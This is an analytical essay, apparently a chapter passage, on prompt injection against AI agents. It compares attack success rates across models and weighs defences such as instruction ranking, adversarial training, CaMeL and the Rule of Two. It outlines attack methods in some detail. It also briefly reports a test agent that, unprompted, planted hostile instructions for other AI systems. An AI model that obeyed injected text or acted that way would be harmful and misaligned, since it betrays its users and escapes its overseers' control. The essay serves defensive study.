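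*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model of that generation, was at 20.0%, almost the same as the older GPT-5.5.

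OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test from September, with 1,810 attacks from two of the 2026 rounds. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate in Anthropic's table is 20.0%, so rates from the two tests can't be compared directly. Opus 5 failed a tenth as often as Sol in Anthropic's test, and Astra failed about a third as often as Sol in OpenAI's. That suggests Opus 5 was harder to attack than Astra, but only if both companies ran Sol in the same way. Neither test includes Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came out later in September.

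The table also includes two tests that did not use attacks from Gray Swan's public rounds. The figures for Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, come from SuperAlign, which reproduces results from Anthropic's system card. The figure for Beam, a model anyone can download, comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Safeguards are protections added around the model, such as filters or warnings in its instructions.

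| Model | Test and publisher | Attempts | Attack success rate | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% | Unclear |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 15 | 16.5% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% | Unclear |
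| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% | On |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | Automated attacker, Anthropic | 200 | 0% | Off, and on |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Automated attacker, Anthropic | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | Automated attacker, Anthropic | 200 | 57.1% | On |
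| Beam | One fixed message, Reflection AI | 1 | 3.1% and 3.6% in two tests | Off |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 varied widely between settings. An automated attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against the model in a restricted coding task, but succeeded 78.6% of the time when it operated a computer without safeguards. A firm that used only the coding result to choose an agent for its office computers would badly underestimate the risk.

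Browser agents appear to have improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent on Opus 4.8 about 31% of the time before safeguards took effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the corresponding result for Opus 5, running in Anthropic's own software, as 0% across 129 test scenarios. But 129 scenarios are too few to establish that the problem is gone. If they were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, an agent vulnerable in about 2.3% of those situations would still have a 5% chance of passing all 129.

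Developers may also have prepared for some of these tests. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks that had worked on its own models, so that it could make those models more resistant. A low success rate on attacks from an earlier round may therefore partly reflect training on the same or similar attacks.

OpenAI's two sets of results illustrate the difference this can make. In an internal test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red sent hostile content to Astra. The model resisted 99.79% of these indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. On the attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three. Both results are evidence of progress, but the second better indicates how Astra would fare against attackers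 it was not trained to resist.

OpenAI also tested how agents respond to hostile messages from other agents. It gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. If it based the revisions on Sol's failures, the test would target Sol's weaknesses in particular and exaggerate Astra's advantage.

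### Open models and fixed attacks

Reflection AI compared Beam with ten other open models in two tests. Each attack was a message in a tool's output, such as the body of an email, written to look like a request from the user to do the attacker's task first. Reflection AI used the same wording for every model and did not change it when attacks failed.

The results varied widely by model. With no protective instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never obeyed the message in 1,509 attempts, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 almost never did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, obeyed in 32.5% of attempts in one test and 38.6% in the other. Inkling 1T obeyed in 43.4% and 45.4%. A developer who picks a model without checking its resistance may get one that obeys a crude impersonation almost half the time.

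The low rates are harder to interpret. The message comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that Reflection AI adapted, so developers have had the chance to train their models against it. Reflection AI states that its results measure resistance to one fixed impersonation, not to attackers who adapt. A rate can also be low because the model is not capable enough to carry out the attack. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the message in only 4.6% of attempts in the second test, but it completed just 21.7% of its tasks without an attack.

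### One success in many attempts

A low attack success rate may give only temporary protection against an attacker who can keep trying, since one success is enough. The earlier formula for meeting at least one hostile page, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts, where *p* is now the success rate per attempt. At the 0.5% rate of Opus 4.5, the best model in the second competition, an attacker would have a 39% chance of success within 100 attempts and over 99% within 1,000.

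Real attempts are not independent, however, and in published results the success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

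The second competition gives the same impression. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. They did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

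The main reason is that some targets are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time in ten scenarios and never fails in another ninety, for an average of 0.5%. After 100 attempts in each scenario, an attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the ten weak ones and never in the rest. The chance of success in a scenario picked at random is therefore about 10%, whereas it would be 39% if every scenario had the average failure rate. Attempts are also similar to one another. If one version of a trick fails against a model, the next probably will too, so repeating it a hundred times adds little.

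Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. Participants in the second competition could use a failed attempt to improve the next one. An attacker can also reuse an attack that has worked. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 0.5% rate therefore applies while an attacker is still searching for a working attack, and the chance of success per message may be closer to 50% once they have found one.

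The formula thus tends to overstate the danger to a randomly chosen target and can understate the danger to a weak one that the attacker has chosen. Gray Swan tested Beam with an automated attacker, Shade, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The scenarios were drawn from 85 recorded tasks in which an agent wrote code or worked as a personal assistant. Reflection AI reports that individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. Judged only by the rate per attempt, Beam would seem safe in cases where an attacker could beat it with an afternoon of automated work.

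### Scattered and persistent attacks

The same low rate can therefore mean very different things depending on how hostile content reaches an agent. Consider first a company whose agents read ten million web pages for their users. At 8 hostile pages per million, they will meet about 80 injections. If 1% of these succeed, close to the rate in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, the expected number of hijacks is

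10,000,000 × 0.000008 × 0.01 = 0.8

Spread over 10,000 users whose agents each read 1,000 pages, that is less than one chance in ten thousand per user. A typical hijack would also be only a nuisance, given the instructions most web injections contain. Attackers do not try again after a failure, because they do not know which agents have visited their pages.

Suppose someone wants Dana's payroll file and sends her assistant a new message every working day. If each message has a 0.5% chance of working, half the average for web injections, the formula gives a 39% chance that at least one of the first hundred will succeed. The competition results suggest that the true figure could be much lower or much higher, depending on how well Dana's assistant resists attacks in this situation.

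Repeated attempts are harder outside a competition. Participants saw the agent's answer every time and lost nothing when an attempt failed. Dana's attacker may see no reply, and each failure risks discovery because the assistant may mention the strange request in its summary. Dana could block the sender after the second attempt. An attacker who can write from many addresses, or on a website that the assistant visits every day, is harder to block.

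If thousands of firms use assistants that run on the same model, an attacker can also spend weeks finding one message that works and then send it to all of them. The firms' failures are then correlated, because their assistants share the model's weakness. The first competition's organisers warned that failures could be correlated across different models too, because attacks transferred readily between them. However, a model's maker can notice a large campaign more easily than a message to one office.

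Suppose a persistent attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts against a particular user. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the developer would have to hold the success rate per attempt to about 0.001%. The 0.2% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 is 200 times that, although it comes from attacks that Gray Swan chose for their strength. Even if a model achieved the lower rate, a tester would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a success to be 95% confident of it, which is more than all the participants in the second competition made against 13 models.

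## How much can training and system design do?

No practical test can show that an agent will withstand every attempt by a determined attacker, so developers train the model to resist more attacks and design the software around it to limit the damage when one succeeds.

### Ranking the sources of instruction

In 2024, OpenAI first trained models to rank their sources of instruction and check whether a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one. Willison notes in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that the researchers rejected the simpler option of having models refuse every instruction in untrusted text, because some such instructions are harmless and refusing them makes the product worse. According to The Decoder, the 2024 version had three levels, and a 2026 version added a fourth for developers.

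*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rule, which starts with every response the model could give. The rule then goes through the instructions from the system, the developer, the user and finally tool outputs, in that order, and at each level keeps only the responses that satisfy the instructions there. If a level's instructions would leave no acceptable response, the rule ignores them.

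Each of their training tasks pairs a simple high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a lower-ranked message meant to override it. A second model writes that message, tests it on the model in training and revises it, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. A short program then checks whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as those involving a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and the model fails these if it refuses. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model refused more harmless requests and its helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

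To test the training, OpenAI paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and a retrained version of it. The attackers revised their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained one. A monitor that checked the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%. The retrained model became slightly worse at ordinary conversation.

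These people attacked small tasks like the PIN example that were of the same types as the training tasks, so the figures are weak evidence about an assistant with access to a mailbox. In two tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark.

Taken literally, the ranking also doesn't rule out instructions that don't conflict with the user's. Dana asked for a summary of her mail and did not forbid her assistant to forward files, so an agent could follow both her instruction and the thief's. To refuse the thief's, the agent needs the further principle that text from a tool cannot create new tasks.

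### Training on successful attacks

Developers also collect attacks that work on their agents and retrain the agents to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar cycle. Staff, automated attackers and outside researchers find attacks, and Google generates variants of each one and retrains its filters and Gemini model on them. Gavish reports that fewer attacks now succeed but gives no rates.

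A larger collection of attacks does not necessarily produce a stronger defence. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used to train either copy. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the PISmith collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy.

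They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The table gives the number of tasks out of 40 in which the most successful attack hijacked the agent. Its last column shows results for a third collection, which they built with their own tool, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good runs | 11 | 19 | 8 |
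| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded for good runs | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each, and one of them favours PISmith's collection. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are good evidence that thousands of extra attacks can fail to improve a defence, but weaker evidence that they make it worse.

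He and colleagues suspect that the extra attacks were mostly repeats. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns the same reward for using it again. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but those features measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could score well on variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these attacks sees many versions of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

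To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, and reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. They then measured how well each tool's strategies explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's reached about 0.6, because it pays the attack tool an additional reward for novelty:

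novelty reward = *s* × (1 − *e*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and *e* is how fully the strategies already collected explain it. A reworded old attack therefore earns almost nothing extra, and neither does a novel attack that fails.

PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defence in all four comparisons. Its collections were also the largest, so the number of attacks may have contributed. But on Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE collected only 16% more attacks than PISmith, which seems too small a difference to explain why hijacked tasks fell from 19 to 8. The researchers do not claim that repetition is the only cause, and they have not compared their strategy scores with human judgements.

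### Checking each action against the request

PIPETTE's own training method also teaches the agent to make two checks in its reasoning before each action. It first looks for instructions or attempts at redirection in the content it has just read, then checks whether each action it plans serves a goal that the user's request authorised. Outside text may supply facts for that goal but may not authorise a new one. The second check fills the gap in the ranking, because forwarding the payroll file doesn't contradict a request for a summary but doesn't serve it either.

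The model first trains on examples of this reasoning that it generated itself. It then trains on tasks with and without attacks. On an attacked task, it receives a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. A second model grades whether the first made the checks.

A single reward for a whole run is a blunt signal. An agent that ignores the attack but gives up on the task scores 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker, so agents can learn to stop whenever something looks suspicious. He and colleagues therefore score each token as well. They know where the injection is during training, so they can calculate how likely the model would be to write the same token after an instruction to ignore the injection, and how likely after an instruction to follow it. The score depends on

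log(*P*ignore / *P*follow)

which is positive for tokens that belong to the user's task and negative for tokens that belong to the attacker's.

The complete method barely affected ordinary work. On 97 tasks without attacks, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 63, up from 60, and three other open models stayed within one task of their original scores. The method also cut the average success rate of five fixed types of attack against Qwen3-4B from 33.3% to 0.5%. In a separate test of one of these attacks, training without the checks reduced the attack success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the checks lowered it only to 2.4%, but raised the share of user tasks that the agent finished under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%.

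Adaptive attacks were more successful. With about 250 attempts per task, the stronger of two automated attackers hijacked the original GPT-OSS-20B in 37 of 40 tasks and the retrained version in four. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, retraining cut the count from 28 to two. But the attacker was a small model, and nothing in its instructions targeted PIPETTE's checks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

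Even a perfectly trained second check would let some attacks through. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to pay the outstanding invoices. Paying the supplier serves her goal, and an account number is the kind of fact that outside text is allowed to supply. If the number comes from the false note in her mailbox, the payment passes the check and the thief gets the money.

### Planning for an agent that is sometimes fooled

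OpenAI compares an agent with a customer support worker. A cap on refunds limits the loss when a customer fools the worker, and OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a person in the agent's position would have, and to build those. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) points out that a valid login may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions its user has authorised there.

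OpenAI's analysis of sources and sinks helps developers decide where to put controls. An attacker needs both a source and a sink, so a control at the sink (the tool that sends email, for example) can stop an attack that nobody recognised at the source. OpenAI reports that most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it pass private information from a conversation to a third party, and that the model usually refuses. For cases in which the model has been persuaded, a safeguard called Safe Url checks whether the agent is about to transmit information from the conversation, and if so either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

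Links need such a safeguard too, because an agent can leak data just by opening an address that contains it, as in the ShadowLeak attack. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company compares a link's exact address with an index of public web addresses, which it compiles without access to users' conversations. A public address is unlikely to contain Dana's private data, so the agent may open it. If the address is not in the index, the agent tries another site or Dana sees a warning. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites insufficient because a trusted site may forward visitors elsewhere.

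A more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker get past this check, because the check looks only at the web address. This also makes its protection narrow. OpenAI acknowledges that a page with a public address can still contain lies or hostile instructions.

Fixed rules like these are also quick to change. Gavish writes that when someone finds a new attack, Google can update its rules on user confirmation, links and combinations of tools through a settings change, which is faster than retraining a model.

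### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, controls the agent's whole plan. In an example adapted from Willison's explanation of the design, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Dana asks her assistant to send Tom the document he requested at the last meeting. She adds that the document's name and Tom's address are in the meeting notes.

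1. A "privileged" model reads Dana's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract the address, fetch the document, and send it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself.
4. The software labels each value with its origin and with who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted.
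5. Before sending the document, the software applies a policy, for example that documents may go only to known addresses. If the address is unfamiliar, it asks Dana.

Suppose someone has added to the notes an instruction to forward the payroll file. The instruction cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the notes. CaMeL resembles a parameterised database query in this respect. An attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address for Tom. CaMeL would then stop at step 5, whereas an earlier design that Willison proposed in 2023, which had the two models but not the labels, would have sent the document to that address.

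He et al. tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B. Without attacks, the defended agent completed 57.7% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 1.7%. With Llama-8B, the defended agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the undefended one, so any loss in task completion on this benchmark is small.

The design reduces performance much more for agents that operate a computer, which normally look at the screen before deciding on each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents and retains at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models. It also describes an attack that the fixed plan does not prevent. If the plan contains a choice, such as paying an invoice at once if it is overdue, hostile content can influence which branch the agent takes, even though the plan allows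 every step.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database contained a planted instruction, which passed through the first two agents as untrusted data and did no harm there. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the entire request as its user's words and planned an extra email to an outside address. Dana's mail assistant and bookkeeping agent could fail in the same way.

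Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without the CaMeL defense, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% when separate channels were added. Agents completed fewer tasks with this setup, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### The Rule of Two

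Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler design rule, based partly on Willison's warning about the combination that makes data theft easy. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrusted content;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent may have any two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. Dana's assistant has all three, so it breaks the rule. To comply, it would have to lose one of them or its autonomy.

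| What Dana's firm restricts | What the assistant can still do | What Dana gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Read and answer mail from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | Research suppliers on the web and fill in forms | Help with her mailbox and files |
| Outside action | Summarise all her mail and draft replies | Replies to new contacts without her approval |

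Any of the three restrictions would prevent the theft of the payroll file, and none requires the assistant to recognise the hostile message. An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Meta says the rule does not cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. An assistant that follows the third row of the table can still falsely tell Dana that her supplier has a new bank account.

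### What the defences cost

Some defences stop attacks but also keep the agent from doing its work. In tests by He and colleagues, when Meta's PromptGuard filter flagged an item, the agent lost the whole item, including the information it needed. Against one type of attack on Qwen3-4B, the filter cut the attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% with no defence and 58.1% with PIPETTE. If Dana's assistant used such a filter, anyone who could edit a shared document could prevent the assistant from reading it by adding an obvious injection.

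Approvals let more of the work continue, but they take up the user's attention. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) combined a filter with a check on every tool call and tested them on the OpenClaw agent, running on GPT-5.3-Codex. In their tests, the combination blocked every attack that would otherwise have succeeded or referred it to a person, and it interrupted 1% of 899 harmless tool calls. They designed it for this benchmark, so it may do worse elsewhere. At a 1% interruption rate, an assistant that made 300 harmless tool calls a day would interrupt Dana about three times, which seems bearable, but a stricter policy could easily interrupt her thirty times.

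Debenedetti and colleagues list user fatigue among CaMeL's problems, and OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms train people to click through without thinking. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag. CaMeL also needs someone to write and update its policies, which Willison says he finds hard even after two decades in application security.

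The remaining drawback is that the agent can no longer do some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses designs that gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. CaMeL cannot handle Dana's "please deal with Tom's request", because the plan depends on what Tom wants and the privileged model is not allowed to read his message. Dana could instead ask for the minutes of last month's meeting to go to Tom, which CaMeL would handle well, but she would first have to read the message and decide what to do about it.

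### What design leaves to the agent's judgement

Training and design reduce different parts of the expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile message fools the agent, and *D* the most damage that a fooled agent can do before someone intervenes. The expected loss from the message is then at most

*p* × *D*

Training lowers *p*, and design lowers *D*. Suppose Dana's firm lets the assistant pay invoices but caps payments to new accounts at £500 a day. If a persistent attacker eventually finds a message that works, the cap still holds, and the attacker gets at most £500 that day. If the firm checks its payments every evening, that may be the whole loss.

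But a limit applies equally to a genuine £400 invoice and a forged one. Setting it to zero would prevent the fraud but also stop the assistant from paying any new supplier. With any higher limit, somebody has to decide which invoices to believe, and Dana has delegated that decision to the assistant. Requiring the supplier to confirm through a known phone number would settle many cases, but some agents will still face true and false requests that they cannot tell apart, as in the impossibility argument.

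Other tasks involve no payment or outgoing message to control. An assistant that compares products or ranks job applicants has to form an opinion from text whose authors want to influence it. It should not follow every instruction in that text, but it also should not ignore what the authors claim about themselves, because it has to assess those claims. CaMeL could prevent any application from making the assistant send an email or open the payroll folder, but the quarantined model would still produce the ranking after reading every applicant's attempt to influence it.

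## Does "an attacker made it do that" excuse an agent's failure?

However well a developer trains an assistant and limits what it can do, a thief may one day get Dana's payroll file out of it. The developer might then answer that a criminal tricked the assistant. That would be true, but it would excuse the failure only if coping with such tricks was not part of the assistant's job. The argument can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

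1. Outside interference excuses a thing's failure only if it lies beyond the conditions in which people intended the thing to work.
2. For an agent that someone puts to work on open inputs, such as mail from strangers or the public web, hostile content lies within those conditions.
3. Therefore hostile content does not excuse such an agent's failure.

Suppose a burglar opens a front-door lock in ten seconds with a bent wire. The lock's maker can't defend the lock by blaming the burglar, because people buy front-door locks to keep burglars out. If the burglar drives a lorry through the wall instead, the lock has not failed. And if the wire opens a bathroom lock, nobody will complain to the maker, since a bathroom lock only has to stop people from walking in by accident.

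In the first premise, the intended conditions must include whatever the developer can foresee from the way it sells the product. Otherwise, any developer could excuse any failure by writing a narrow enough label. For example, a developer could advertise its product as an assistant for all your mail, then add in the small print that it is suitable only for mail from trusted senders.

The second premise can hold even if hostile content is rare. A smoke alarm may go twenty years without a fire, and its owner would still be right to return it if it stayed silent during the first one. Any one user's agent rarely encounters an injection on the open web, but a developer can foresee that some of its agents will. The premise fails for an agent that reads only material from trusted people. Dana's bookkeeping agent never opens outside mail, but once the firm lets it take requests from the mail assistant,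 strangers can reach it indirectly. Whoever connected the two agents changed the conditions in which the bookkeeping agent has to work.

### Blame, cause and recurrence

Someone who asks whether an attack excuses an agent's failure may want to know who is to blame, what caused the failure, or whether it will happen again. The attacker's role affects each answer differently.

An attacker's involvement matters a great deal when assigning blame. The thief committed a crime, and neither Dana nor the developer did. A good enough deception can clear a human employee completely. Few managers would punish a clerk for paying a forged invoice that would have fooled anyone. It is doubtful whether software can deserve blame at all. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) criticises talk of agents going "rogue" as one of the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that obscure important issues. But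 we can still ask whether the thief, the developer or Dana's firm is to blame.

The attacker is also a cause of the failure, since the leak would not have happened without the planted email. However, the email had an effect only because the assistant followed it, and finding hostile content in an agent's input does not prove that the content changed what the agent did. In the email experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, for example, the assistant running on Llama 3.3 overstepped almost as often without a false claim of authority as with one. If the claim never discouraged a reply, the rates imply that only about one in thirteen of the replies to hostile emails depended on it. An investigator who looked only at the hostile emails would have blamed the attacker for all of those replies.

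Recurrence is where the attacker's role gives the least comfort. Let *E* be the number of hostile messages an agent meets in a year, and *p* the chance that it follows one. The expected number of failures a year is

*E* × *p*

Suppose Dana's assistant meets 24 hostile messages a year and follows one in 200. It will leak something about 0.12 times a year, or about once every eight years. If the police catch a thief who sent half of the messages, the rate falls to 0.06 a year. Catching the thief lowers *E*, but the assistant is as easy to fool as before. If 10,000 firms use the same assistant under the same conditions, together they can expect 600 leaks a year.

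Arresting an attacker occasionally helps a lot. A single campaign was behind nearly all the malicious skills found in one audit of a marketplace, so stopping it would have removed most of the danger there for a while. Usually, though, anyone with the victim's address can send the next message, so a sensible manager who forgives a deceived clerk will also introduce a new procedure for checking bank details. Likewise, the conclusion that hostile content "does not excuse" an agent's failure is most convincing when it means that the failure is evidence of how the agent will perform, whoever is to blame.

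### Design floods

A developer could reply that this attack was extraordinary, and that failing against some attacks cannot be a fault because no agent can resist them all. Engineers who build levees have to deal with both points. No levee can hold back every possible flood, so before building one, they choose a design flood, which is the largest flood the levee must withstand. They might choose one with a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

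The choice of standard determines in advance how to judge a failure. If a levee breaks in a flood smaller than the one it was designed to hold, the builders cannot blame the heavy rain. If a larger flood pours over the top, the levee has still met the standard, and any complaint should go to the people who chose it. Rarity alone does not excuse a failure, because a flood with a 1% annual chance has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of happening at least once in 30 years.

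A developer could state a similar standard for Dana's assistant. For example, an outsider who knows only what is on the firm's website and sends up to 100 messages should have at most a 1% chance of obtaining the payroll file. If the attempts were independent, that would allow a success rate of about 0.01% per message. The standard clearly covers a stranger's email that simply asks the assistant to forward the file, however rarely such emails arrive, but not a thief who has taken over Tom's account and studied months of his mail. If that thief succeeds, the excuse holds, because the attack was extraordinary in how much access and knowledge it used beyond what the standard assumes.

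A standard of this kind also allows some failures. If 1,000 firms each faced such an outsider, about ten could lose their payroll files and the assistant would still meet the standard. One leak therefore doesn't prove that the assistant is defective, though a hundred would be strong evidence that it is. The impossibility argument is another reason to judge an agent by its record over many requests, since some errors are unavoidable when true and false requests look alike.

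Developers describe compatible aims, but more loosely. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that Google designed its defences to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex, which is a more modest aim than stopping them all. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but adds that this is "not always feasible or cost-effective depending on the application". In these statements, neither company specifies how strong an attack the agent should withstand, so a developer can call any successful attack extraordinary afterwards.

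Unlike floods, attackers look for weak points and change their plans after failing. Engineers can define a design flood by how often it occurs, but attackers send more of whatever works, so past frequency is a poor basis for an agent's standard. The attacker's knowledge, budget and number of attempts are a better basis. Even then, the standard needs regular revision, because new tools can bring a once unaffordable attack within a limited budget. For example, a tool might let an amateur write in an hour the kind of message that used to take an expert a week.

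How much protection an agent needs also depends on what it can access. An assistant that can reach only meeting minutes needs less resistance to attack than one that can open the payroll folder.

### The guilty attacker and the careless operator

Holding the assistant to a standard does not let the thief off. Blame is not a fixed sum that people must divide, and a burgled householder can want the burglar in prison and a refund from the lockmaker. Trouble starts when the attacker's guilt becomes the whole explanation. For example, the OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents, which covered the companies that used "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in assistants' memories. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* attributes the harm to "AI system misuse". That is a fair description of what the companies did. But Microsoft had found that the effect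 varied between assistants, so the assistants' own behaviour mattered as well. (The entry's text is AI-generated and confuses the number of planted prompts with the number of companies, so it is weak evidence of what the OECD's staff think.)

An attack on an agent may sometimes have no guilty human behind it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that one of them, without being told to, tried to place hostile instructions where it believed other AI systems would read them. If Dana's assistant had read and obeyed such instructions, it would have been the victim of an attack that no person intended. The people responsible for the attacking agent would have to answer for it, but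 nobody could excuse the assistant's failure by blaming a criminal, because there would be no criminal to blame.

A developer can also blame the operator, the firm that set up the agent. Dana's firm allowed a program that summarises mail to send files to strangers, and a more cautious firm would have required approval. That decision explains why one message could do so much damage, but not why the assistant sent the file that morning. The assistant had held the same permission for months without sending the payroll file to a stranger. In the terms used earlier for expected loss, the operator's choice raised *D*, the damage a fooled agent can do, and left *p* unchanged.

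The strength of the objection depends on the developer's instructions and default settings. Suppose the instructions clearly state that the assistant must not open payroll data without an approval step, and the firm switches that step off to save time. The firm is then using the product in a way the developer ruled out. By the first premise, the developer has a good excuse, and most of its responsibility passes to the firm. If the product instead arrives with sending switched on and no warning, the firm is only following the developer's own idea of normal use. In both cases, the assistant is likely to leak data again until someone restores the approval step or makes the assistant harder to fool.

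### Two leaks of one payroll file

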